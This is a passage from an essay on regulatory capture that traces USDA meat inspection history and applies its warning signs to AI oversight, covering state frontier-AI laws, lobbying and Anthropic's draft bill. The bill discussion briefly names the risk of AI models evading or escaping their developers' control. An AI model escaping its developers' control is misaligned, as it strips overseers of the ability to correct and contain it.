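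The Trump administration has since moved both to loosen and to tighten oversight of meat companies. In July 2026 the USDA was planning to rescind a 2024 rule against discrimination, retaliation and deception in livestock and poultry markets. Wallace (2026), in *USDA reviews beef grades, rescinds Biden-era rules*, reports that the Meat Institute, the packers' trade association, welcomed the plan. The department had also postponed until the end of 2027 a rule on how poultry companies pay their growers. In September, while cattle producers were criticising the administration's decision to allow more beef imports, the President ordered the department to investigate packers more vigorously and hire more investigators. Zajkowski (2026), in *New Beef Order Directs MCOOL Review*, notes that this order and a companion order mostly direct agencies to use existing powers and write recommendations.

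These disputes come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than anything else in the USDA's record since 1906. The companies said what they wanted, lobbied for it and got most of it. They often got it from Congress or from political appointees, so the agency would still have lost even if its staff had been perfectly independent. But people disagree about whether the rules serve the public interest. Supporters think dominant packers underpay farmers and overcharge shoppers. The Meat Institute replies that stricter rules would raise costs and discourage contracts that reward farmers for better animals. Some ranchers agree, and *Cattle Producers Pleased by Withdrawal of Anti-Free Market USDA Rule* reports that the National Cattlemen's Beef Association opposed the 2024 proposal.

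### Safety rules after scandals and outbreaks

The 1906 Act exempted meat sold within one state, and by the 1960s this left about a quarter of processed meat without federal inspection. Some states barely inspected it. After newspaper reports and a campaign by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Congress passed the Wholesome Meat Act of 1967, which required states to make their inspection at least equal to the federal system. The federal government would pay up to half the cost, and federal inspectors would take over in states that did not meet the standard.

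Neither system could detect the bacteria that now cause most serious illness from meat. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Safer Meat and Poultry Require Updated Slaughter Inspection Practices* explains that the 1906 methods worked against diseases such as tuberculosis, which left signs an inspector could see or feel. A carcass carrying *Salmonella* or dangerous strains of *E. coli* looks normal. The USDA had long treated such bacteria on raw meat as the cook's responsibility, since proper cooking kills them.

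In early 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain infected more than 700 people with *E. coli* O157:H7, and four children died. In September 1994, Michael Taylor, the new head of the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), told a meat industry convention that the agency would treat raw ground beef containing the strain as adulterated. Companies could no longer sell such beef raw, even if customers would cook it thoroughly. The agency also began testing ground beef in plants and shops. Food industry groups sued, and a federal court in Texas refused to block the policy.

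Taylor had been a partner in a law firm that represented the agricultural company Monsanto, and he later became a Monsanto vice president. He had also been a government food lawyer, so his career does not place him clearly with either industry or government. Someone looking for a revolving door would have flagged his appointment, yet his decision was costly to the industry, which fought it and failed to reverse it. One official's record cannot show that moving between industry and government is harmless, but this case shows that checking an official's job history is a poor substitute for examining their decisions.

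By 2010 the rate of reported O157 infections had fallen to nearly half its late-1990s level. Better practices in slaughterhouses and restaurants, some of them adopted in response to the policy, probably also helped.

The USDA has not gone as far with *Salmonella*. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* describes how the agency proposed in August 2024 to treat some contaminated raw chicken and turkey as adulterated, then dropped the plan in 2025. *Salmonella* is much more common on raw poultry than O157 is in beef, so a ban would cost companies far more. Under Stigler's theory they would fight it harder, but even an official who cared only about consumers would have to consider how much chicken the rule would take off the market.

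### The 1996 rule and *Supreme Beef*

In July 1996 FSIS published a broader rule that changed what inspectors do. Each plant must work out where contamination could enter its process, set a limit at each of those points (a minimum cooking temperature, for example), monitor whether the limit is met, and keep records. Inspectors still look at meat, but they also check that the company's plan works. The rule gives the company more responsibility for safety, but it also gives inspectors records to check.

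FSIS tested for *Salmonella* to find out whether the plans worked. The standard for ground beef was a contamination rate of 7.5 percent, about the national average. Inspectors took 53 samples, and the plant passed if no more than five were positive. A plant exactly at the standard had about a 20 percent chance of failing through bad luck. FSIS would withdraw its inspectors only after three failures in a row. The chance of that happening to such a plant was less than 1 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

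Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef bought from slaughterhouses, failed the *Salmonella* test three times in 1998 and 1999. In the first round, 47 percent of its samples were positive. When FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, the company sued, and the National Meat Association joined the case on its side. Supreme Beef argued that the bacteria had arrived in the meat it bought. In *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that the test could not distinguish a dirty plant from a clean one with contaminated supplies. The law let USDA act against insanitary conditions in a plant, so the department could not close a plant solely for failing the test.

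The court's reading of the law was reasonable, and FSIS could have tested the slaughterhouses' beef before it reached the grinder. But the ruling removed the penalty that had made the new system more than paperwork. As with the ICC in 1897, an industry used the courts to weaken an agency that had been trying to restrain it. The agency kept testing and later published which plants did badly.

### Fewer inspectors on faster lines

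The USDA first tried in the 1970s to give company employees some of its inspectors' work. *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse* (Merck 2020), a history dissertation at Duke University, takes its title from what inspectors and consumers said about those plans. A pilot project in the late 1990s went further by having company staff sort carcasses while inspectors watched. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that inspectors had to examine the carcasses themselves. The department put an inspector back on each line, and in 2002 the same court accepted the revised project.

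That version became the model for new rules on poultry in 2014 and pork in 2019. Both systems are optional. Company employees remove animals and parts that look unfit before they reach the government's inspectors, so the line needs fewer inspectors. A single inspector stands near the end of a poultry line. The table shows how much time an inspector has for each animal if the line runs at full speed.

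| Line | Speed | Time for each animal |
|---|---|---|
| Older poultry system | About 35 birds a minute per inspector | 1.7 seconds |
| New poultry system, 2014 limit | 140 birds a minute | 0.43 seconds |
| New poultry system, limit proposed in 2026 | 175 birds a minute | 0.34 seconds |
| New pork system, standard limit | 1,106 hogs an hour | 3.3 seconds |
| New pork system, fastest waiver | 1,450 hogs an hour | 2.5 seconds |

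In less than half a second, an inspector can notice a badly bruised bird and not much else. Defenders answer that nobody can see *Salmonella* in two seconds either, and that inspectors do more good taking samples and checking sanitation elsewhere in the plant. This argument also came from outside the industry. A National Academy of Sciences committee called for more attention to invisible hazards in 1985, and Pew made a similar case in 2017. The argument supports moving inspectors to more useful work, but it does not by itself support faster lines.

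The 2019 pork rule also removed the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour. A meatpackers' union sued, and in 2021 a federal court restored the limit because the USDA had asked for comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. The department later let six plants run faster under waivers. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026), published in February, proposed removing the limit again. The department also proposed raising the poultry limit that month. Inspectors could still slow a line if the plant lost control of contamination or they could not examine every carcass. Until the 2026 pork proposal becomes final, the old limit applies to plants in the new system without waivers.

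FSIS cites data from the six plants, which slaughter about 19 percent of the country's market hogs, as evidence that they controlled contamination at higher speeds. Its central estimate is that the pork proposal would bring companies about $262 million a year in benefits and save the agency $1.6 million. The summary of these estimates has no line for consumers or workers, though consumers would gain if competition forced companies to cut prices. The proposal would also stop requiring plants to certify each year that they monitor working conditions. FSIS says it has no authority over the safety of company employees.

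The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) object that the standard for running lines faster is vague and comes with no matching safeguards. In DTN's *USDA Proposes New Line Speeds Rule* (2026), the head of the Meat Institute says it has supported such changes "through four administrations". That is clear evidence that the industry wanted the changes, but it also shows how long the industry had to wait. Whether the public loses depends partly on whether the public interest includes preventing injuries to workers, as the union argued, or only the safety of the meat.

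Merck rejects "simple explanations of capture or regulatory overreach" for this history. Merck argues that companies and government have always shared the work of inspection, and that each reform shifted some of that work between them as officials traded off cost, safety and quality. This account describes the rules better than the claim that a strong government regulator surrendered to industry, and it explains why officials with different politics kept returning to similar plans. But it is compatible with capture, because lobbying can affect how much weight officials give to cost. Sharing the work is safest when the government can check the company's part and punish failures, and *Supreme Beef* had reduced the government's ability to punish them.

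### Boar's Head

In 2024 deli meat from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused an outbreak of *Listeria*, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator. Ten people died. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reports that inspectors had repeatedly recorded violations at the plant that went unresolved. The inspectors worked for the state of Virginia, which inspected the plant on the USDA's behalf under a cooperative programme.

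The government had the information it needed, so information capture is a poor explanation. Inspectors may have grown used to the plant's condition, or supervisors may have treated each violation as a separate minor problem. Either can happen without any effort by the company, and repeated reports with no consequences would look much the same in a captured agency as in a badly run one.

From January 2027, FSIS will phase in a programme in which regular inspectors take four swabs from surfaces whenever they sample ready-to-eat meat. Specialist officers used to do most of this surface testing, at irregular intervals. If a swab contains the dangerous species of *Listeria*, the agency will sequence its genome and compare it with reported illnesses. That could help trace an illness to a plant, which gives companies a stronger reason to stay clean. The programme does less to prevent a failure like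 the one at Jarratt, where inspectors had already found problems and nobody made the company fix them.

### What follows from the dual mandate

The USDA has a dual mandate to promote American farm products and police the companies that sell them. The same conflict exists within the Agricultural Marketing Service, which now enforces the 1921 Act and also supervises industry-funded advertising for beef and pork. *Promoting Fair Competition in Livestock Markets and Expanding Market Access* (White House, 2026), the President's September order, directs the department to pursue packers harder. It also calls for cheaper meat inspection with fewer reporting requirements, and for wider use of the cooperative programme under which Virginia inspected the Jarratt plant.

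The mandate clearly affects the reasons officials give. In a USDA statement defending the 2026 line-speed proposals, Secretary Brooke Rollins described the job as ensuring "affordable, safe, and abundant food" and said the changes would lower production costs. Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* reports that the department pushed to keep slaughterhouses open early in the Covid-19 pandemic, although the virus was spreading among their workers. A regulator with no duty to maintain the food supply would have had less reason to do that, though a president might have ordered it anyway.

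It is much harder to show that the mandate makes meat less safe. The USDA also banned O157 from ground beef. In October 1994, a few weeks after Taylor announced the ban, Congress put food safety under its own under secretary, separate from the officials who market farm products, but kept both in the USDA. The new office wrote both the strict rule of 1996 and the line-speed proposals of 2026, so separating the two jobs within the department has not settled whether the mandate affects safety.

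The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees most other food, has no duty to promote farming. It inspects many food factories only once every few years, while USDA inspectors visit meat plants every working day. The difference comes from the laws and budgets Congress gave each agency, and removing the USDA's promotional role would not change those.

In competition policy, the department's legal duty to promote agriculture does not consistently favour either packers or ranchers. It can mean helping packers sell more meat or helping ranchers get a better price from packers. The department's choice has depended more on Congress and the president of the day than on this duty.

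## What warning signs do the two histories give, and do they carry over to AI?

Capture explains only some of the ICC's and the USDA's failures. Judges severely weakened the ICC in 1897, and Congress stopped the USDA from finishing most of its rules on unfair practices. An agency that fails for reasons like these can look captured but needs a different remedy, so a warning sign is useful only if someone can check what caused it.

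### Other reasons a regulator fails

| Diagnosis | What the record should show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The agency has the power and money to act, but its decisions move towards the industry after firms press for them | Make the agency less dependent on the industry |
| Weakness | The agency tries to act, asks for more staff or powers, and fails against firms with and without political friends | More money, expertise and legal power |
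| Hostile courts | The agency issues strict orders and judges overturn them | A clearer statute |
| Political control | Decisions change after elections or new spending laws, against the advice of the agency's staff | Removal protection and secure funding |
| Conflicting legal duties | Similar compromises recur under different presidents and officials | Rewrite the duties or divide them between agencies |

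The wrong remedy can do harm. Protecting officials from removal makes it harder to dismiss those who already favour the industry, and closing an agency that only lacked money leaves nobody to do its work. The causes of an agency's failure can also overlap. Railroads fought the cases that crippled the ICC, and an industry can lobby for a small budget or for procedures that slow an agency down, so finding that an agency is weak does not rule out industry influence as the reason.

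The political scientist Stephen Skowronek traced the weakness of early American agencies to the government that created them. In the nineteenth century, courts and political parties carried out most of the functions of national government. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Skowronek*, politicians patched this system between 1877 and 1900 instead of replacing it, because it had brought them to power. They built stronger agencies after 1900, but Congress and the president then fought over who controlled them. Skowronek's *Building a new American state* covers the army and the civil service as well as railroad regulation. The army is a useful comparison because it regulated no industry that could capture it. Its reformers also got little more than stopgaps before 1900, so the early ICC could have been just as weak even if the railroads had done nothing. Skowronek's account explains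 less about the ICC after 1935, when the agency had ample power over trucking and used it to keep newcomers out.

Inexperience is another possible source of weakness. *The Novice Administrative State* (Glock, 2022) examines every appointment to five federal commissions, including the ICC, between 1887 and 1935. Until the late 1920s, political and regional balance mattered more than expertise in choosing members. Lawyers and politicians thought of commissions as a replacement for juries, and expected members to learn their subject by hearing cases. A novice might defer to a railroad's lawyers without favouring the railroad. But inexperience alone would not explain why the ICC became more accommodating to the railroads after 1920, when it had more experience.

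The historian Thomas McCraw thought that "capture" and "public interest" were both too simple as explanations of regulation. According to John and Smith's *Beyond the New Deal*, he suspected that an industry's economics narrowed the choices open to any regulator. Railroads, for example, had high fixed costs and tended towards rate wars whatever officials thought of them. If McCraw was right, industries with similar economics should end up with similar regulation even where their lobbying differs, and making officials more independent would change little. The economic historian Gavin Wright later objected that the corporate structures McCraw treated as natural had settled only in the 1920s and were already changing by the 1960s. This objection is even stronger for the AI industry, whose structure is only a few years old.

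McCraw (1975), in *Regulation in America*, also criticised a book on Wisconsin's railroad commission for assuming that the state's rates were too high. Without evidence of this, nobody could say whether the commission had failed the public by leaving them unchanged. Many accusations about AI rules have the same weakness, because people who call a rule too lax or too strict often have no agreed estimate of the risk.

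In *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (2014), the legal historian William Novak argues that the capture thesis relies on an outdated history of American regulation and that its main insight is old. Progressive reformers knew that private interests could corrupt government, and they designed much of their regulation to limit that influence. Reformers with that aim could still have failed, but this history weakens the case for abolishing agencies, because the legislatures that would take back their work were also open to business influence.

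The capture thesis has support from both the left and the right. Novak, in *Law and the Social Control of American Capitalism*, calls it a curious result of agreement between "New Left historians and New Right economists". In McCraw's view, however, the economist Stigler had adapted the historian Kolko's model to fit his own beliefs about markets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

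### Four warning signs

One warning sign is a safety rule that keeps out newcomers. In 1889 local butchers lobbied for inspection of live animals, a rule that a carcass from Chicago could not meet. Such a rule may be innocent if newcomers are more dangerous or if officials cannot check them in any other way. A researcher can compare the harm caused by newcomers and by established firms, and ask whether an easier test would have caught the same hazard. Inspectors could have examined the cattle in Chicago, which suggests that the butchers wanted more than safety.

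Unequal cost alone does not show capture. A $5 million safety test would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion AI model and 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million one. But if the cheaper model could do the same damage, there would still be a good reason to test it.

One warning sign is that enforcement falls while violations do not. In 2006 the USDA's inspector general found that the agency policing livestock markets had reported far more investigations than its staff could account for. Fewer penalties may mean that more firms are obeying the law, so researchers need a measure of violations that doesn't depend on how hard the agency is looking, such as random inspections. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 plants break a rule and the agency fines 40 of them, but some years later it fines only 20. If random inspections show that the number of violators has also fallen to 40, a violator's chance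 of being fined is still one in two. If there are still 80 violators, that chance has fallen to one in four.

The next step is to check the agency's budget. If its staff has also halved, weakness is a better explanation than capture, unless the industry lobbied for the cuts. Weingast's budget comparison included regulators of workplace safety and nuclear power. Researchers could extend it to an AI agency once the agency had a few years of budgets.

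Reliance on company data is a warning sign in both railroad and AI oversight. Railroads withheld evidence from the ICC and saved it for the courts. An AI regulator may have no source other than the company, but it can repeat a random sample of the company's tests and check which way the errors run. If honest mistakes are equally likely in either direction, about 10 of 20 errors should favour the company, and the chance that 18 or more would do so is about 1 in 5,000. Such a result would show that the company's reports are slanted, though perhaps from optimism rather than deceit. If officials learn of the slant and keep accepting the reports, that is evidence of capture.

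One warning sign is an agency that defends its industry against outsiders, as the ICC did when it helped the railroads win their antitrust exemption in 1948. Such an agency may only be following its statute, though, and the ICC could argue that it was doing its duty under the 1920 Act. To distinguish capture from following the law, a researcher can sort decisions by who asked for them and who objected, then look for cases where the agency sided with established firms even though neither the law nor its staff's analysis required it.

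Checking for capture requires a wide sample of a regulator's decisions. In one opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled that judges had several times had to protect barge lines from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Yet in the Southern Railway's grain case, the ICC protected barges from a railroad. Either kind of case alone would give a misleading picture of whom the ICC served.

### How AI oversight differs

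The strongest evidence against the ICC came from the prices of trucking permits and truck freight. An AI regulator that tries to prevent catastrophes won't produce such figures, because catastrophes are rare. If a strict regulator kept the chance of a disaster to 0.5 percent a year and a captured one let it rise to 2 percent, the strict regulator would have a 95 percent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the captured one would have an 82 percent chance. A decade without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence of which kind of regulator the country had. It would also be unsafe to repeat the trucking experiment by removing the rules to see what happened.

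Meat safety is a closer comparison to AI than freight rates are. Researchers can study smaller failures that come before a disaster, such as a skipped test or a warning that nobody acted on. At the Boar's Head plant in Virginia, inspectors' unresolved reports were a warning before anyone died. For AI, such records would have to cover what happens inside the developer, because many failures there would never reach the public.

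The small number of frontier developers makes these records harder to interpret statistically. If a regulator oversees five companies and its penalties fall from two a year to one, the change means almost nothing, so researchers would have to read the individual decisions. But such a regulator can examine each company far more closely than the USDA can examine every meat plant.

By Stigler's reasoning, having few firms also makes capture easier. But AI developers are rivals and may want different rules, as the railroads did in 1887. One developer may support a law that another fears, so a researcher has to identify which companies pressed for it.

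Newcomers may also struggle for reasons unrelated to regulation. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes AI as layers of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, any of which a dominant company can use to hold back rivals. A start-up might fail because a competitor controls the computing power it needs. A fall in the number of developers is therefore weak evidence that safety rules are keeping newcomers out.

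Brookings prefers a comparison with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required regulators to stop companies from using their control of networks to exclude competitors. For AI, it proposes guaranteeing fair access to computing power and models first and regulating safety afterwards, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see. That argument conflates access for competitors with access for inspectors. Federal meat inspectors entered the packers' plants without the packers having to share them with rivals. The telecommunications record is also mixed, and Brookings acknowledges that the industry became more concentrated after 1996. The comparison is more useful for competition policy than for controlling dangerous models.

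Fast technical change adds another innocent explanation, because a rule can become useless before anyone has time to capture the agency that enforces it. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computer operations to train and cost more than $100 million. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of a model at that computing threshold could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the cost fell at a steady rate, about 28 percent a year, it would drop below $100 million in less than a year and a half. The bill would then have stopped covering new models at that threshold, although it would still have covered developers who kept spending more on larger ones.

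Falling prices can produce a gap that looks like the result of lobbying, and in this case both contributed. An earlier draft also covered models that needed less computing power but were likely to perform as well, and legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected. Researchers need to compare successive drafts to separate the two effects. Once a law is in force, it also helps to know whether companies supported or resisted efforts to update it.

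Secrecy makes the warning signs of capture harder to check. Railroads regulated by the ICC had to publish their rates, and much of the dispute over its decisions happened in open court. An AI regulator may have good reason to withhold test results that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model, but the same secrecy could hide a decision to let a developer ignore a serious risk. Outside reviewers with access to the secret evidence could compare what officials knew with what they told the public.

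National security also gives the government its own reasons to favour developers. It may want their products for defence, or want them to stay ahead of foreign rivals. An agency that relaxed a rule for those reasons would be under political control and might not be captured. The developers would benefit either way, so the relaxed rule alone would not show whether the cause was political control or capture. The order of events would help to distinguish them, especially whether officials raised the security argument before or after the developers did.

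### Steamboats, meat and the Red Flag Acts

A July 2026 law review Note, a short article by a law student, compares SB 1047 with older safety laws that failed to prevent harm or caused it. It covers American steamboat laws, the food and meat laws of 1906, and Britain's Red Flag Acts. It mainly concludes that AI regulation needs technical expertise, a central authority and rules that can adapt.

The steamboat history supports the argument for a central authority fairly well. In 1838 Congress had local judges appoint steamboat inspectors but did not define "safe". The law barred inspectors with a financial interest in building steamboats, and judges struggled to find qualified people without one. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress responded with detailed rules on boilers and lifeboats and,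 in 1871, a national Steamboat Inspection Service. Standards that vary between inspectors are a problem for any dangerous technology, and AI regulators face the same shortage of independent experts.

The evidence that the first law failed is weaker. Accidents continued after 1838, but the Note gives no accident rate per passenger or per voyage. Steamboat traffic was growing, so deaths could have risen even if each trip had become safer. The Note says in a footnote that the 1838 law may have succeeded. It also overstates the achievement of 1871 by suggesting that steamboat safety needed no large reform afterwards. In June 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York with rotten life preservers that the national service had recently approved, and about 1,000 people died.

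On meatpacking, the Note argues that the large packers' support undermined the 1906 Act, and warns that AI companies could gain similar influence over the board that SB 1047 would have created. The warning is reasonable, but the history behind it comes largely from Newman and Kolko and leaves out the packers' defeat over sanitation. The Act's failure to require dates on cans would have been a better example of the packers' influence. The Note also treats meat inspectors' closeness to the companies as a risk, then recommends the nuclear industry's resident inspectors, who have offices at the plants they oversee. It points out that the nuclear inspectors report to independent regional officials, but meat inspectors don't report to the packers either; they report to the USDA. Without evidence that the nuclear inspectors are stricter, the example doesn't show how to avoid the problem.

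The comparison with the 1906 drug law also holds only in part. That law regulated whether labels listed a medicine's ingredients accurately, but not whether the medicine worked. The Note sees the same mistake in SB 1047's use of computing power and cost, but the bill used those figures only to decide which developers it covered. Those developers would still have had to assess their models' risks and be able to shut them down. Cosmetics are a better parallel, because the 1906 law left them out although some were as toxic as the drugs it covered.

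Britain's 1865 Act limited steam vehicles to 4 miles an hour on open roads and 2 in towns, with a person carrying a red flag at least 60 yards ahead. Some of these vehicles weighed 14 tons and had caused fatal accidents in narrow lanes. Horse-carriage operators and railways had also reportedly lobbied for the Act, so it may be a case of a safety rule that kept out newcomers. The Note mentions the lobbying but mainly blames Parliament's failure to foresee lighter vehicles. Either explanation could be right for 1865, so the better test is who resisted changing the Act once one-ton motor cars had greatly weakened the original safety argument.

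The Note repeats the claim that the Acts delayed British motoring by three decades and cost the country its early lead, but says that proving it is beyond its scope. Petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, and Parliament relaxed the rules in 1896, so the Acts could have held them back for about ten years. The pioneers Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler were German, which is another explanation for Germany's early lead.

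The Note's lessons conflict on how much a legislature should decide. It faults SB 1047 for leaving technical details to a state agency and a board, as the 1838 law left them to local inspectors. Yet it praises the 1871 Act for giving a national agency broad power to write safety rules, and the Red Flag Acts show that a number fixed in a statute can become badly outdated. SB 1047 would have given the details to one state agency, which is closer to the 1871 arrangement than the 1838 one. But the bill left the agency too little discretion over the cost threshold, because legislators fixed it at $100 million and gave the agency no power to lower it.

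## Are AI developers shaping the laws that will govern them?

AI developers have lobbied on the main American AI safety bills since 2024, and legislators or governors have weakened several of those bills before they became law. It is harder to show that developers captured any of the laws, partly because they disagree about what the laws should require. The table shows who oversaw frontier developers in December 2026.

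| Overseer | Legal basis | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the US federal testing centre | Office of the Department of Commerce, with no statute of its own | Tests models that developers agree to share |
| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Requires published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Requires published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers; fines of up to $1 million |
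| Illinois | SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Requires annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Office | AI Act of 2024 | Can demand information, test models and seek fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government research body, with no statute of its own | Tests models that developers agree to share |

New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York.

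California's law is less than a year old and the other two state laws have not taken effect, so there are few enforcement decisions to examine. Nearly all the evidence about capture therefore concerns how the laws were written.

### Seventeen interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied capture in American AI policy in 2024, when there had been little research on it. That January and February, they held 17 interviews with experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, Britain and the EU. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

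The interviewer asked what AI companies wanted from policy, then showed the experts a list of ways in which industries gain influence and asked which mattered most. These were the most common answers:

| Channel of influence | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners with officials |
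| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of how they trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared that companies would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised. One of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their study that they had.

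The interviews give a good picture of what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, but they are much weaker evidence of what worked. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Without more agreement on the goals, researchers will struggle to meet the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a definition of the public interest.

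The experts disagreed most about the revolving door. Some thought it was not yet a serious problem, while others expected it to become one once there were rules to interpret. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official once known as a critic of the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

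### Comments, lobbyists and election money

American agencies usually have to invite written comments before they make a rule. If companies use this process for information capture, their comments should contain more technical evidence than anyone else's. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It analysed 2,664 of the 13,698 comments collected, after excluding short and duplicate ones.

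Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than every other group except individuals. In a comment as long as a typical business comment, businesses cited about four sources, trade associations about seven, civil society groups about nine and universities nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but when they cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review.

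These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with studies. But a company can influence an agency without citing anything, by describing internal tests that nobody else has seen. Such a comment would score low on this measure, though it might make the agency more dependent on the company than a long list of public sources would. The study also left out private meetings and did not measure whether agencies followed the comments. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had more influence on final rules than others did.

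AI lobbying has grown quickly. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, increased its lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Spending by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each company spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

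Developers and their investors also funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. These early commitments do not show how much each side had spent by November.

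Early figures suggest that the side opposed to state regulation had far more money, but they do not measure the effect of its spending. Leading the Future supported candidates in both parties, so the Democrats' victory in both chambers does not by itself show that its spending failed. The industry's split still matters for a theory of capture, because the small industry with a common interest that Stigler described would not pay for opposing campaigns.

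### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and called its proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft is unusually direct evidence of what a developer wanted from the law.

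According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

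Even then, as *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains, the Department of Commerce would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department or to any independent evaluator. The bill required the court to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The early ICC depended on courts in a similar way.

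The bill would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. It gave the Department of Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Relying on Congress is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own view of how slowly governments act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, had compared political institutions to a talking tree that takes a full day to say hello.

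Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's existing proposals as a bill, that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices, and that the text did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates a bill to ask for what is in it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Cimino conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

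Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape control, and attributes the rest to Anthropic's desire to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. That motive would be defensive, like the packers' lobbying in 1906. It also points to the best argument for the court procedure, that a government able to block any model could use that power to punish a company it disliked. This justifies involving a judge, but not having the judge consider only one side's harms.

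### Amodei and Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, attacked the same draft for regulating too much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

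On November 30 Amodei published a separate outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements:

- risk assessments by developers;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies;
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that help to build their successors;
- wider measures to control the pace of frontier development.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture". The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

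The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a fuller argument for being suspicious of AI safety laws. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted them for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because they removed legal competition for the day. In AI, the Baptists would be sincere safety advocates, who make a law respectable, and the bootleggers would be the leading developers, who make sure the law costs their smaller rivals more than it costs them.

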